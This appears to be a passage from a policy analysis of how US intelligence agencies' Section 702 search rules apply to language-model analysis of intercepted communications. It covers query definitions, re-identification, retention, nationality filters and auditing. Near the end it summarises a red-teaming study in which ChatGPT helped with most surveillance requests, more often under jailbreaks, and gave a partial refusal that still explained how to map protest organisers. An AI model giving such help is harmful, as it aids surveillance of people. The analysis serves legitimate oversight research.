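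One of the Daily Herald report's anonymous sources also said that the newer filters were not aimed at Americans, though analysts could use them to reach large amounts of Americans' information. The government had left the filters out of its counts because it did not consider them queries. This makes a scheme to hide searches less likely.

Gerstell's view is most convincing for the failed deletion and the misleading marks. The FBI acknowledged both problems, disabled the alert and deleted nearly all the items it had wrongly kept. His view is less convincing for the participants filter, because ending its use did not reveal how agents had used it. The Justice Department also knew about the tool for months before the FBI switched it off.

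The NSA's automatic searches can't be called errors either, since the government examined them and defended them as lawful. The reported appeal suggests that the government takes a similar view of at least some of the newer filters. If so, the government and the court disagree about what counts as a search, and better training or more careful programming won't settle that. Switching off the FBI's first filter evidently did not lead the agencies to treat other filters as queries.

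Oversight also relies on software. NSA staff must report within five business days of learning that a target is in the United States or is an American. In August 2024 the agency began moving these reports to a new system. Late reports rose from 63 in June through August to 889 in the next three months, with an average delay of about 11 business days. The government said the NSA was not making more targeting mistakes as a result, but the Justice Department was learning later about the ones that occurred.

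Critics sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. In an April 2026 briefing, the Brennan Center argued that the new opinion shows "systemic violations" of RISAA continuing at the FBI and spreading to the NSA and CIA, with the Justice Department apparently approving of the FBI's second tool. But the Center had not seen the opinion and relied on press reports, and most of RISAA's search rules apply only to the FBI. The NSA and CIA do have rules of their own. If the judge ruled as reported, an NSA analyst needed approval from the agency's lawyers before using a filter to pick out the woman in Ohio and read her emails.

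## Does AI analysis count as a search?

Nobody applied the search rules to the FBI's participants filter because nobody recognised a click on a menu as a query. Language models make queries harder to recognise, because an analyst can ask a model a question in plain English and get back the name of an American whom nobody had searched for. How well the rules protect that person depends on which parts of the model's processing legally count as a search.

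### What do the NSA's rules count as a query?

The 19 July 2024 version of *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw Section 702 data from an NSA system. The data can be content or metadata. The definition does not require a person to type or choose the term.

Five activities fall outside the definition:

- a search that cannot return raw Section 702 data, because the user has no access to it or has excluded it;
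- processing;
- sorting the results of an earlier query by their attributes, such as date or time;
- examining or altering messages in order to minimize them, for instance with a script that replaces an American's name with "U.S. Person 1";
- searches of records captured by systems that monitor users' activity.

Processing is the most important of these for AI. It covers anything needed to make the data intelligible, and any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. Software may, for example, label every message by language without running a query. But an action is not processing if it shows information to a person, or if software produces information without anyone looking and makes "affirmative use" of it for an investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. The procedures do not define "affirmative use".

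An action that isn't processing counts as a query only if it also uses a term to retrieve raw data. Some of what a language model does may be neither processing nor a query.

Extra rules apply to a U.S.-person term, which is one "reasonably likely to identify one or more specific United States persons". It can be a name, a phone number or a set of details that together point to someone, such as "the woman who runs the Turkish bakery in Dayton". A trained analyst may have to decide case by case whether a term qualifies. The fact that Boeing is an American company doesn't make "Boeing 737" a U.S.-person term.

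NSA lawyers must approve a search of message content in advance if it uses a U.S.-person term, and the approval lasts up to a year. A search of metadata with such a term needs only a written statement of facts. In both cases the agency must record the term, the date, the user and the reason, and keep the record for at least five years. The procedures don't require this record for searches without a U.S.-person term, although other NSA rules may.

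### How has the surveillance court ruled?

The NSA added this treatment of processing in 2023, and the surveillance court approved it on 11 April that year. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labelling and indexing as examples of processing, and notes that analysts often cannot search data until software has processed it.

FISA has no exception for processing, so the court had to decide whether the NSA could write one into its own rules. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, explains the court's reasoning. The court considered retrieval essential to a query, and labelling a message retrieves nothing. The court treated everything from the search term to the retrieved information as a single action. In its view, the threat to privacy comes when the information is inspected, whether by a person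 or an algorithm, or when an agency uses it.

The court gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without human involvement. She would be harmed even though nobody had read her emails. The limit on "affirmative use" excludes such a system from the processing exception.

The court also examined a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller data sets from a larger pool. It held that the system did not run queries, because analysts still had to run a query to see anything in the smaller sets. Those sets were also less likely to contain Americans' information. On the Fourth Amendment, the court found that processing intrudes very little compared with human review and may improve privacy.

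This reasoning is convincing for a label such as "Turkish" or "spreadsheet", but less so for "probable protest organiser", which is already a conclusion about a person. The definition of processing seems to cover both kinds of label, as long as nobody sees them and no system acts on them.

In April 2024 the court approved an automated tool at the CIA. Its purpose was "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. ODNI (2024) described the tool as a way to process Section 702 data more efficiently without a query. According to the Texas Law Review note, it mines and processes incoming data. An analyst must opt in to the tool when submitting a query, and then receives only information related to the query's terms.

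The CIA's procedures had no separate category for processing. The court approved the tool anyway, because it retrieves nothing until an analyst runs a query that follows the rules. The government has redacted the details of how the tool works.

Courts disagree about whether each query is also a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that it is, so each query about an American must be reasonable in its own right. The surveillance court rejected that view in 2024 and judged the programme's rules as a whole. The disagreement matters more with AI agents, since one might run 200 queries to answer a single question. The appeals court's approach would require each of those queries about an American to be reasonable, while the surveillance court's would require only that the queries follow reasonable procedures.

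### Do agencies use language models on this data?

No public description of the NSA and CIA systems identifies a language model. The Texas Law Review note infers that they probably resemble a search engine built on one, because they organise data when it arrives, before anyone queries it. This is weak evidence that they use a language model, because ordinary keyword indexes and software that translates messages or tags phone numbers also work this way.

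There is better evidence that the NSA has language models and wants AI to help with analysis. Press reports from 2026 say that the agency has used Anthropic's Mythos models. In September its cybersecurity chief said that AI would do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). These reports do not establish that analysts use language models on raw Section 702 data.

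Secrecy makes it hard to learn more. Common Dreams reported that the American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA for records about its AI tools after the agency released none in response to a request. If the surveillance court has considered AI in the Section 702 programme, its analysis is classified, according to Just Security.

The public record doesn't support the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in principle to let their models ingest the whole Section 702 database. *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026), by the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth, says it is "plain" that they did. But OpenAI said that its agreement excludes the NSA, and Anthropic's reported offer to analyse FISA material was part of talks that failed. Some agency has probably tried a language model on this data, given how useful one would be, but nobody has shown it publicly.

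### How does search by meaning work?

A traditional search engine keeps an index that lists the documents containing each word. A search for "protest" finds only documents that contain that word or a variant the software is set up to match.

A language model can instead convert each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they have no words in common. The software stores these vectors in an index. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector and retrieves the documents with the closest vectors.

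Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the method. Suppose the first number roughly measures how much a text concerns public gatherings and the second how much it concerns food. The question "Who is organising the protest?" becomes (0.9, 0.2). A message that reads "I've booked two buses for Saturday, tell everyone to bring a whistle" becomes (0.8, 0.3), and a message about lentil soup becomes (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is:

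similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The message about buses scores 0.99 and the one about soup scores 0.32, so the software retrieves the first, although it does not contain the word "protest". In practice, the numbers in a vector rarely have such clear meanings, and search engines often combine this method with keywords.

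A language model can then read the retrieved messages and write an answer. It can also write new search terms based on what it finds and search again.

### One question under the NSA's rules

Suppose the woman in Ohio has sent the message about buses and whistles to the man in Istanbul. An NSA analyst fears that someone will attack the US consulate in Istanbul during a protest, and asks a language model connected to raw Section 702 data, "Who is organising the protest?" The table applies the NSA's 2024 querying procedures to each step, assuming the model does not refuse.

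| Step | Is it a query? | Is it a U.S.-person query? | Record required | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing: software makes a vector for every message in advance | No, it is processing | No | None | None |
| Search terms: the model converts the question and writes extra terms | Only once the system uses the terms to retrieve data | Yes, if a term is likely to identify a specific American | Term, date, user and reason for any U.S.-person term | NSA lawyers, before a U.S.-person term selects content |
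| Retrieval: the system passes the 50 closest messages to the model | Almost certainly | Not if the analyst's question is the only term | None for that question | None for that question |
| Summary: the model summarises the 50 messages for the analyst | Probably not a new one | Unclear if the analyst asks about one American | Unclear | Unclear |
| Named answer: the model names the woman in Ohio | Probably not a new one | Apparently not, because the definition depends on terms and not on results | None | None |

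The NSA could hardly call the retrieval step "processing", because an analyst started it and wants to see the result. She must therefore meet the three-part query standard, which requires, among other things, specific facts that make the query likely to return foreign intelligence. A threat to the consulate would probably be enough. The same question about a peaceful march in Columbus, Ohio, should fail.

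The procedures don't specify whether a vector is a "term". It probably is, since a U.S.-person term "is not limited to any single category of information or technology". If vectors didn't count, the NSA could avoid every search rule by converting words into numbers.

**Search terms.** After reading the first 50 messages, the model might search with the woman's email address to learn more about her. That address is a U.S.-person term whether an analyst or the model chose it, so NSA lawyers should approve it before the search. But the standard refers to "the person conducting the query", who must have a foreign intelligence purpose and a factual basis. An analyst who doesn't know that the model has added the address can't have a factual basis for using it. The published rules do not explain whether the model must stop and wait for approval, or whose reasons the NSA should record.

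Summarising shows information to a person, so it isn't processing. If the model uses only the 50 messages, it retrieves nothing new, which makes summarising more like reading than searching. The exception for sorting doesn't clearly apply, because a summary does much more than arrange messages by date.

A follow-up question such as "What else did the woman in Ohio write?" is harder to classify. If reports of the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on filters are accurate, this question should also count as a U.S.-person query.

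The gap is largest when the model's answer names the woman. The analyst learns her name and what she did without using a U.S.-person term, so no lawyer has to approve the search. The querying procedures also don't require a record that would lead an auditor to the search. Their extra protections apply only if the analyst or the model then searches for her. Minimization rules still limit what the NSA may keep and report about her.

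The analyst could even ask, "Which Americans are organising the protest?" This question is about Americans, but it arguably doesn't identify any "specific" U.S. person, because the analyst doesn't know who the organisers are. A narrower question, such as "Which American booked the buses?", comes closer to identifying one. The published definition leaves such questions to case-by-case judgement.

None of these procedures applies to messages that an agency collected abroad under Executive Order 12333. The FBI has no specific rules for searching that data for information about Americans, according to Just Security. It needs a "valid purpose" and must comply with the law.

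A company's contract could have the same gaps. If OpenAI's ban on deliberate surveillance forbids only what the law forbids, and if the company extended its agreement to the NSA, the named answer would probably be allowed. The contract that Anthropic was reportedly negotiating with the NSA would have barred the model from processing Americans' data. In ordinary English, "processing" covers every step in the table, but in the NSA's procedures it excludes showing information to a person. A contract that used the NSA's definition would forbid the indexing but might permit the named answer, the opposite of what a privacy clause should do.

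### Do language models weaken the search rules?

A Just Security essay argues that language models weaken three protections: the search rules, the masking of names and the deadlines for deletion. It assumes that the search rules for Americans apply only when someone types an identifier, such as a name or email address. The NSA definition is broader, since it also covers descriptions and has no exception for terms written by a machine. But the essay is correct in its main point, that a model can lead an analyst to a particular American even though nobody entered anything that identified her.

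Restore the Fourth goes further, claiming that agents would not need to log or justify a prompt. But at the NSA, a prompt that retrieves raw Section 702 data is a query, so the analyst must have a proper justification. The logging claim is more accurate, because the querying procedures require a record only for U.S.-person terms.

This gap existed before language models. An analyst could always search for "consulate" and "bus" and read the results, including Americans' messages. But if the search returned 5,000 messages and each took a minute to read, she would need about 83 hours. A model can go through them in minutes. Analysts' limited time used to restrict how many Americans they came across this way, and no rule has replaced that limit.

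A model can also make mistakes, such as treating a joke as a plan or confusing the woman who booked the buses with another passenger. Just Security warns that analysts may trust a confident answer too much, and that agencies may be unable to trace a model's statements to particular sources, which intelligence standards require. Tracing is easier when the model answers from retrieved messages and cites them, because the analyst can open and check them. But the model can still misread a message, and the government has not disclosed whether it uses this method.

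### Can a model undo masking?

An official who wants to see a masked name must ask the agency that wrote the report. The agency decides whether the official needs the name and logs the request.

A model might work out the name without a request. Suppose a report identifies someone who shipped two centrifuges to Istanbul in March only as "a U.S. person who sells used laboratory equipment near Toledo." A model that can search business directories and shipping records might find only one seller who fits. Just Security cites studies that demonstrated this kind of re-identification and argues that it could influence which leads officials follow without leaving an obvious record.

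The search rules would not help, because they cover only raw data. The report has already gone through minimization, so using a model to guess a name from it and public records is not a query of Section 702 data.

How often this would work depends on the details in the report and on what else the model can search. A model could learn almost nothing from a report that contains only "a U.S. person contacted the target," but an occupation, a town and a date might narrow the candidates to one. Results from other kinds of data therefore don't show how often it would work on intelligence reports, which often leave out details to protect sources. A wrong guess could also make officials suspicious of someone who has never had contact with a target.

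Knowledgeable officials have always been able to guess some masked names correctly. With a model, officials could try this on every report with little effort. Agencies could respond by having a model try to identify the person before they send a report out, then removing the details that revealed who it was. Masking would then be safer than it is now, though some reports would be less useful.

### Can a model keep data past its deadline?

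Agencies can keep unreviewed messages past the usual five years if a senior official determines in writing that they serve an authorised foreign intelligence requirement. Just Security argues that a model could write such justifications in enormous numbers, leaving the official to sign them. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful, hoping that a model will later find connections they missed.

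The official's signature would then offer much less protection. If a model produced 10,000 justifications and the official spent two minutes on each, checking them would take 333 hours. An official with a week would have to approve most of them unread. There's no public evidence that an agency has used a model this way. But the FBI has kept data too long because its software counted automatic marks as human review, so automated labels can interfere with deletion even when nobody intends it.

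It is also unclear what an agency must delete. If a system has made a vector and a summary from the Ohio woman's email, deleting the email doesn't remove either. The summary may reveal almost everything she wrote. A sensible reading of the rules would treat both as copies of her information, but the published querying procedures don't address this.

Training a model on raw messages would be a more serious problem, because the model might later reproduce parts of them and it is difficult to remove one person's messages from a trained model. The NSA's minimization rules (2023) do not restrict activities "necessary to create, test, or conduct technical maintenance" of systems that process or store Section 702 data. The 2024 querying procedures have a similar exception, though the agency must still record any U.S.-person terms it uses. Government lawyers could argue that training a language model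 is part of creating such a system. Critics could reasonably reply that training on raw messages is not "necessary", since developers can train most of a model's abilities on other text.

AI could equally help agencies delete data sooner. A model could identify messages about family news and medical appointments within days of collection, whereas an analyst may never open them. Whether AI shortens or lengthens retention depends mostly on what agencies use it to look for.

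### Can software intrude on privacy if nobody looks?

Supporters of automated analysis argue that software that sorts messages without anyone seeing them intrudes less than a person who reads them. If a model scans 5,000 messages and an analyst sees only three, the people who wrote the other 4,997 are better off than if the analyst had read them all. The surveillance court accepted a similar argument when it approved the NSA's system for making smaller data sets.

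AI could also apply privacy rules more consistently than people, who get tired and may be curious about a neighbour. Software that compared each search term with the approved request could have caught many of the typing errors behind the FBI's recent violations. A model could check every written justification, replace names in every draft report, and stop analysts from searching for an American without approval.

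These are good reasons to use AI for compliance. They are weaker as a defence of AI analysis, because making searches easier encourages agencies to do more of them. An agency that once examined 50 people's messages might use a model to examine 50,000 people's messages and show analysts the 500 most suspicious people. Analysts would then read the messages of ten times as many people as before, even though they would see only 1% of those searched. A consistent model can also make the same mistake about everyone who writes in a particular dialect.

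The Texas Law Review note proposes human observability as the threshold for legal scrutiny. Under this test, an automated system should face closer scrutiny only when it makes protected information observable outside the system. The note builds on law professor Orin Kerr's argument that a digital search happens when information is exposed to human observation. Kerr leaves AI queries out of his analysis, but the note extends his argument to them.

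The test also covers some automated actions. If an algorithm puts the woman in Ohio on a no-fly list, the listing is observable even if nobody has read her emails. Information that stays inside the system is "inert", in the note's term.

This test works well for much of the protest example. Indexing reveals nothing, so it needs no extra scrutiny, while the answer that names someone clearly needs it. The test is better than the NSA's definition of a U.S.-person query in one respect, because it depends on what the analyst learns and not just on the words of her query. But it only determines when scrutiny is needed, and under the existing rules the answer that names someone can pass that threshold and still require neither a lawyer's approval nor a record.

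A harder case is a system that writes a profile of every American in the data and stores the profiles unread. Under the note's test, they would be inert until somebody opened one. Yet the government would have assembled a file on each person without suspecting any of them, and a single query could reveal years of someone's life. The profiles could also leak, or a later administration could loosen the rules for opening them. If only observation mattered, recording every call in Ohio would be harmless until someone listened. FISA, however, restricts the collection of messages whether or not anyone ever looks at them.

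The NSA's current definition may deal with this case better than the note does. Writing profiles arguably "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for intelligence analysis, in which case it isn't processing. But the government could reply that an unread profile has not been used for anything, and that writing one is just a way to "organize" data. Even if the critics won that argument, they would still have to show that making the profiles involved a query.

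It can also be hard to decide where a system ends. One model might score messages, a second might use the scores to choose new foreign targets, and a third might decide which new messages an analyst sees first. Nobody reads the original score, but it affects what the NSA collects. Under the note's approach, scrutiny would presumably apply when the system acts on the outside world by starting new collection. By then, an auditor might have trouble telling which American's message had influenced the choice of target.

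The note also overstates how well existing law keeps AI out of the final stage of surveillance. It argues that the court has in effect required human analysts to start queries, because each query needs a factual justification beforehand and current AI systems probably cannot supply one without first seeing the protected data. But a model could write a plausible justification from the analyst's question and earlier intelligence reports, without new access to raw data. The court also let the NSA's automatic searches of Section 702 data continue while it waited for a fuller justification.

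Restore the Fourth wants almost the opposite rule, which would count a query each time a model ingests an American's communication. That would cover the unseen profiles and the chain of models, but it would also turn indexing and translation into millions of queries, each of which would need a warrant under the group's proposals. The agency would first have to find out which messages involved Americans, and using a language model to do so would itself count as a query.

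## Can an AI system or its supplier tell who is American?

Any limit based on nationality depends on somebody working out who is American, and people rarely state their citizenship in an email. A woman in Ohio might write to Istanbul from a Gmail address, in Turkish, about a cousin's wedding, without mentioning her citizenship. Intelligence agencies faced this problem before language models existed. They mostly look for evidence of where a person is, and rely on a presumption when they can't establish the person's status.

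### How do agencies decide who is foreign?

An NSA analyst who proposes a Section 702 target must judge the person's nationality and location from the "totality of the circumstances". The agency's targeting procedures list three kinds of evidence, and the analyst consults at least one of them (NSA, 2022; NSA, 2023). *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review note, summarises them as the information that first drew the analyst's attention, what the agency already knows or can infer about the person's location, and classified tools that help confirm that location. For the man in Istanbul, a tip might supply his name and employer, older intercepts might place him in Turkey, and a technical check might show that he logs in from there.

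Most of this evidence concerns location. Phone network data or a login record can show which country someone is in, but not the person's nationality. If an analyst can't confirm the nationality of someone who appears to be abroad, she presumes that he is not a U.S. person.

*Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) contains similar presumptions for anyone of unknown status whose information the agency handles.

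| What the NSA knows about the person | Presumption | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Is in the United States | U.S. person | Identification as a foreigner without permanent residence, or circumstances that point to one |
| Is abroad | Not a U.S. person | Identification as a U.S. person, or circumstances that point to one |
| Location unknown | Not a U.S. person | The same |
| Was once a US citizen | U.S. person | A decision made with NSA lawyers and the Justice Department |
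| Was once a permanent resident | U.S. person | Official papers that ended the status, reviewed with NSA lawyers, or a decision made with them and the Justice Department |

The third row could apply to the woman in Ohio. If nothing in her emails or the account data shows where she is, the NSA may treat her as a foreigner. The NSA also presumes at first that a US citizen who lives in Istanbul is a foreigner.

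Assuming that a person is not American is a reasonable starting point for targets, because the great majority of people outside the United States are not Americans. The assumption is riskier for people who write to targets, since they can be anywhere, and a Gmail address that doesn't show its owner's nationality or location could easily belong to someone in Ohio.

The NSA also rechecks a target's location and status after collection starts. If he turns out to be an American or in the United States, the NSA must stop collecting from him "without delay". When the FBI does the collecting, it must first corroborate the NSA's judgement. PCLOB adds that every known user of an account must be a foreigner abroad. If the man in Istanbul shared his account with a daughter who was a US citizen, the NSA could not target the account once it knew about her.

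From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA complied with its targeting rules at least 99.82 percent of the time and the FBI at least 99.96 percent. PCLOB concludes from these rates that the agencies very rarely target Americans, even by mistake. That is probably true, but the rates don't measure how often analysts get nationality right. They are based on the number of known incidents, including late paperwork and delays in ending collection, relative to the number of phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance. An American whom analysts wrongly presume to be foreign, and who never reveals her nationality, would not be counted as an incident.

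These checks also cover only targets. Nobody writes a justification for each person who emails the man in Istanbul, but a limit on analysing Americans' messages would depend mainly on identifying those people. Under the minimization procedures, even a message between two Turks "concerns" a U.S. person if they discuss the woman in Ohio, unless they mention only public facts about her. A filter that checked only senders and recipients would miss that message.

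### How often does the FBI mislabel its search terms?

The FBI must record whether each term it uses to search raw Section 702 data belongs to a U.S. person. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion, successive sets of reviews found errors in about 5.7 percent of queries (noted in its April 2023 opinion), 2.3 percent (April 2024) and 7.5 percent (September 2024).

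These figures don't show that the FBI improved and then got worse, because the last sample was smaller, one field office made a disproportionate share of the mistakes, and the reviews cover different offices in different months. Suppose reviewers check 100 queries at each of ten offices. If nine offices make two errors each and the tenth makes 57, the overall error rate is 7.5 percent, even though most offices did no worse than in the previous review.

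All three rates combine two kinds of mistake. An agent may label an American's term as foreign, which lets the search skip the extra safeguards, or label a foreigner's term as American, which mainly creates extra paperwork. A quarterly report from December 2024, which separated the two, counted 2,275 U.S.-person queries, 56 cases of an American's term labeled as foreign, and 261 cases of a foreign term labeled as American.

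Of the 56 cases, 32 came from searches for material that prosecutors may have to give to defendants. Staff made 113 of the 261 wrong labels on purpose while updating and testing systems. Even without those 113, the court thought the FBI needed to keep more accurate records.

Most of the remaining errors found were on the side of caution, with 148 foreign terms marked as American and 56 American terms marked as foreign. But 56 is a minimum, because Justice Department lawyers check only some of the queries labelled as foreign.

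An FBI agent usually knows something about the person he is searching for and may have a whole case file. A language model reading an unfamiliar mailbox has much less information, so its error rate could well be higher. The comparison is imperfect because some of the FBI's errors were probably slips or misunderstandings of the rule. In June 2024 the bureau and the Justice Department issued new guidance on what counts as a U.S.-person term. The category isn't obvious. According to PCLOB, it can even include terms that refer to infrastructure inside the United States.

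### Germany's automatic filter

Germany requires its foreign intelligence service, the BND, to use software for some of this sorting. The BND intercepts communications in bulk and must exclude the data of German citizens and of anyone in Germany from its foreign surveillance. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the existing law violated the constitution, which also protects foreigners abroad from this surveillance. The court told the legislature to make the BND filter out domestic communications by technical means and delete any that staff later found.

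Under the revised BND Act, in force since 2022, the service must use automatic filters as far as technically possible and keep them up to date. It must immediately delete protected data that gets through, with exceptions for serious dangers. The law sets no minimum success rate for the filters, and its deletion rule is there because they are expected to miss some protected data.

The German rule is stricter than the American one. The NSA may keep the email from Ohio, but the BND's filter should remove an email from Cologne to Istanbul. A separate law lets the BND intercept some of that traffic.

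Americans would probably be harder to filter out than Germans. Software can easily spot Germany's telephone code or a web address that ends in ".de", but Canada and much of the Caribbean share the American telephone code, and people all over the world use ".com" addresses. A German or American citizen who lives in Istanbul and uses a Turkish phone shows none of these signs.

### What would a 95 percent filter miss?

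Suppose an agency wants to remove Americans from a data set before a model analyses it. In this invented example, the data set covers 1,000,000 people, of whom 50,000 are American. Its filter catches 95 percent of the Americans and wrongly flags 2 percent of the foreigners.

| | Americans | Foreigners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the data set | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed by the filter | 47,500 | 19,000 | 66,500 |
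| Left for the model | 2,500 | 931,000 | 933,500 |

The filter leaves 2,500 Americans in the data, about one in 370 of the people who remain. It also removes 19,000 foreigners, 29 percent of everyone it removes, and some of them may be the people the agency most wants to study.

The fewer Americans there are, the larger the share of removals that are mistakes. If only 5,000 of the million people were American, the same filter would remove 4,750 of them and miss 250, but it would also remove 19,900 foreigners. About four out of five people it removed would be foreign.

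The agency could make the filter more cautious. In the original data set, a version that caught 99 percent of Americans would miss only 500. If that version also wrongly flagged 10 percent of foreigners, it would remove 95,000 of them. An intelligence agency would resist that and a privacy advocate might welcome it, so somebody has to decide how many foreigners the filter can wrongly remove to protect one American.

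More Americans have data slip through if the filter judges each message separately instead of each person. Suppose an American has ten messages in the data and the filter has a 95 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The agency could instead remove a person's whole file as soon as the filter flags one message as American. That would catch nearly every American with ten messages, but it would also remove about 18 percent of foreigners with ten messages, or some 174,000 people if all the foreigners had that many.

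In practice, errors would be correlated. A filter that relies on language and location would recognise most Americans who write in English from Ohio, but would repeatedly miss naturalised citizens who write in Turkish and Americans who live abroad. It could therefore identify 95 percent of Americans overall but a much lower share of those most likely to be in touch with foreign targets.

### What can a supplier see?

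An AI company has less information about nationality than the agency that uses its model. OpenAI nevertheless says that its arrangement with the Pentagon lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, one of which is mass domestic surveillance. It also says it is confident that nobody can cross them. It relies on classifiers, cloud-only deployment, cleared staff and refusals trained into the model.

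A model can be trained to refuse even classified requests, because it still processes the whole prompt. Training should work best when a request is explicit, such as when an analyst asks for a daily record of where a named citizen in Dayton goes. It works much less well when the analyst pastes in 300 emails and asks for a summary of who is involved. The model can look for clues such as an Ohio area code, a mention of an American school district or a complaint about US taxes. But the first two suggest only that someone is in the United States, which is also true of the German student in Chicago.

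The analyst can also tell the model that everyone in the emails is foreign, and the model has no passport records to check this against. The analyst may be sincere, because under the NSA's rules he had to presume they were foreign.

The agency could instead label every message by nationality and have the model refuse to analyse those marked as American. This is probably the most practical way to enforce such a limit. But the company would then be enforcing the agency's judgements, including any labelling errors and its presumptions about people of unknown status. The agency could reduce that risk by adding a third label for these people, although the company would still have to choose how the model treats them.

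Classifiers analyse the same text as the model, so they have no better evidence of nationality. They can be more useful for detecting patterns across many requests, if the company keeps enough records. A single mailbox summary reveals little about its purpose, but 40,000 summaries in a night are clearly bulk analysis. A classifier could detect that activity, but its results wouldn't show whether the 40,000 people were American.

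Someone must also review what the classifiers flag. If a classifier flagged the 66,500 people in the example above and each case took one minute, the review would take about 1,100 hours.

Most of the company's employees could not help, because they may not read classified prompts, and even cleared staff can read only some of them. The NSA's minimization procedures restrict raw data to authorised systems and to people with the right training. Under those procedures, outsiders count as NSA personnel if they do intelligence work under the control of the agency's director. So a supplier's engineer who was allowed to read raw messages would probably be working under the NSA's direction, which makes it harder to call the check independent. She would also have no separate way to find out whether a correspondent was American, so she would have to ask the analysts she was checking.

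OpenAI's engineers don't face this exact problem as long as the company's agreement excludes the NSA. The problem would matter a good deal under Anthropic's reported NSA contract, which bans processing Americans' data.

A supplier that runs its model only in its own cloud controls the safeguards, but this doesn't help it tell who is American. If the model runs on an agency's own computers, the supplier may not control the safeguards either. Anthropic could be in that position if Mythos runs on the NSA's classified networks.

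OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for obvious violations, such as an open request to monitor protesters in Ohio or a sudden surge in summaries of American bank records. It is much less plausible when the system analyzes foreigners' mailboxes that contain some Americans' messages, because neither the software nor the staff can reliably tell which messages are from Americans.

### How do models respond to surveillance requests?

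*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) found that ChatGPT's public version helped with most of the surveillance requests it was given. The study used 110 requests in seven categories, such as profiling individuals, writing surveillance software and planning camera networks. Half were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, which use a false story or another trick to get around a model's refusals. Each request went to ChatGPT in a new session without an account, and one person judged whether the answer gave substantial help.

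ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 percent) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73 percent). When Hussain repeated the 22 failed plain requests with a standard jailbreak introduction, eight succeeded.

ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12), though these might seem the most alarming. It helped least often with requests about disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Some refusals were incomplete. When asked about suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help identify dissidents, but then described how a surveillance system would find a protest's organisers and map their contacts. A supplier that counted only refusals would miss answers like this.

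Hussain developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT and adjusting them, so the 60 percent figure, like the other rates, describes only this set of requests and doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps people spy. Some requests were for things with legitimate uses, such as a face-recognition system for many cameras, which an airport might want. OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model its public site uses, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Relying on a single human judge is a smaller concern, because two other AI models, each with two sets of instructions, agreed with that person on 85 to 95 percent of the answers.

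The results apply only loosely to intelligence work. A model on a classified network may have different refusals, and most of the study's requests were for help building or planning surveillance, not for analysing messages an agency already holds. If anything, "summarise these emails" sounds more innocent than many of the requests ChatGPT accepted. Trained refusals would probably stop very little of that analysis unless the developer trained the model specifically to look for Americans.

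The study also doesn't compare targets by nationality. In one jailbreak, ChatGPT supplied ways to identify foreign nationals at political rallies, but the study included no matching request about Americans. Hussain describes two related tests. SocialHarmBench has 585 requests that cover 34 countries and include surveillance, while the Dictatorship Eval measures how models respond to authoritarian requests, some of them hidden in computer code. Covering many countries doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, because the requests may differ in other ways too.

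No public test appears to compare how a model responds to surveillance requests that differ only in the target's nationality. Researchers could build one fairly easily by writing a few hundred fictional mailboxes, each in four versions. A correspondent would mention her US passport in the first and a Turkish passport in the second, while the third would contain only indirect clues to her nationality and the fourth none. The researchers could then ask the model to profile her, once without comment and once with a false assurance that everyone in the mailbox is foreign.

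If the model refused only when she mentioned her US passport, its limit would protect only Americans who state their nationality. If it refused equally often in all four versions, it would be responding to the surveillance, regardless of the target. The versions without a stated nationality would be more useful, because a developer could pass the first two by training the model to react to the word "American".

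## How could a limit on AI use be audited?

Tests on fictional mailboxes can show only how a model responds in a laboratory. Checking what analysts asked it, and whether they had a proper reason, requires records of real use and people with the access and time to read them.

### Who can check today?

Several bodies oversee how agencies search Section 702 data, but none appears to have a published duty to audit agencies' use of AI on that data.

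| Who checks | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | The agencies' procedures, notices of violations, and answers to its questions | Relies on what the government tells it |
| Justice Department's National Security Division | Weekly logs of FBI searches, and U.S.-person search terms at the other agencies | Has no access of its own to the FBI's search systems |
| FBI internal auditors | Data from the FBI's search systems | Very few staff |
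| Inspectors general | Internal documents and interviews | Review the programme only occasionally |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | Classified records | Has one member out of five |
| Congress | Classified opinions and twice-yearly compliance reports | Relies mostly on what agencies report |
| AI supplier | Prompts and answers, if the model runs in its cloud and its staff have clearance | Can't see what an analyst does with an answer |

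Besides using the FBI's logs, National Security Division lawyers sometimes observe FBI staff at work during field office reviews and training, and according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, they have periodically identified functions in the main search system that lead to violations. The division planned to review the four largest field offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, though it said staffing might change this.

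The FBI's internal auditors have less capacity. They received no logs from one of the bureau's two search systems until March 2025. The team is small and has many vacancies. A hiring freeze in January 2025 held up candidates, and the contract that supplies half the team runs out in 2026. The team's current size does not appear to be public.

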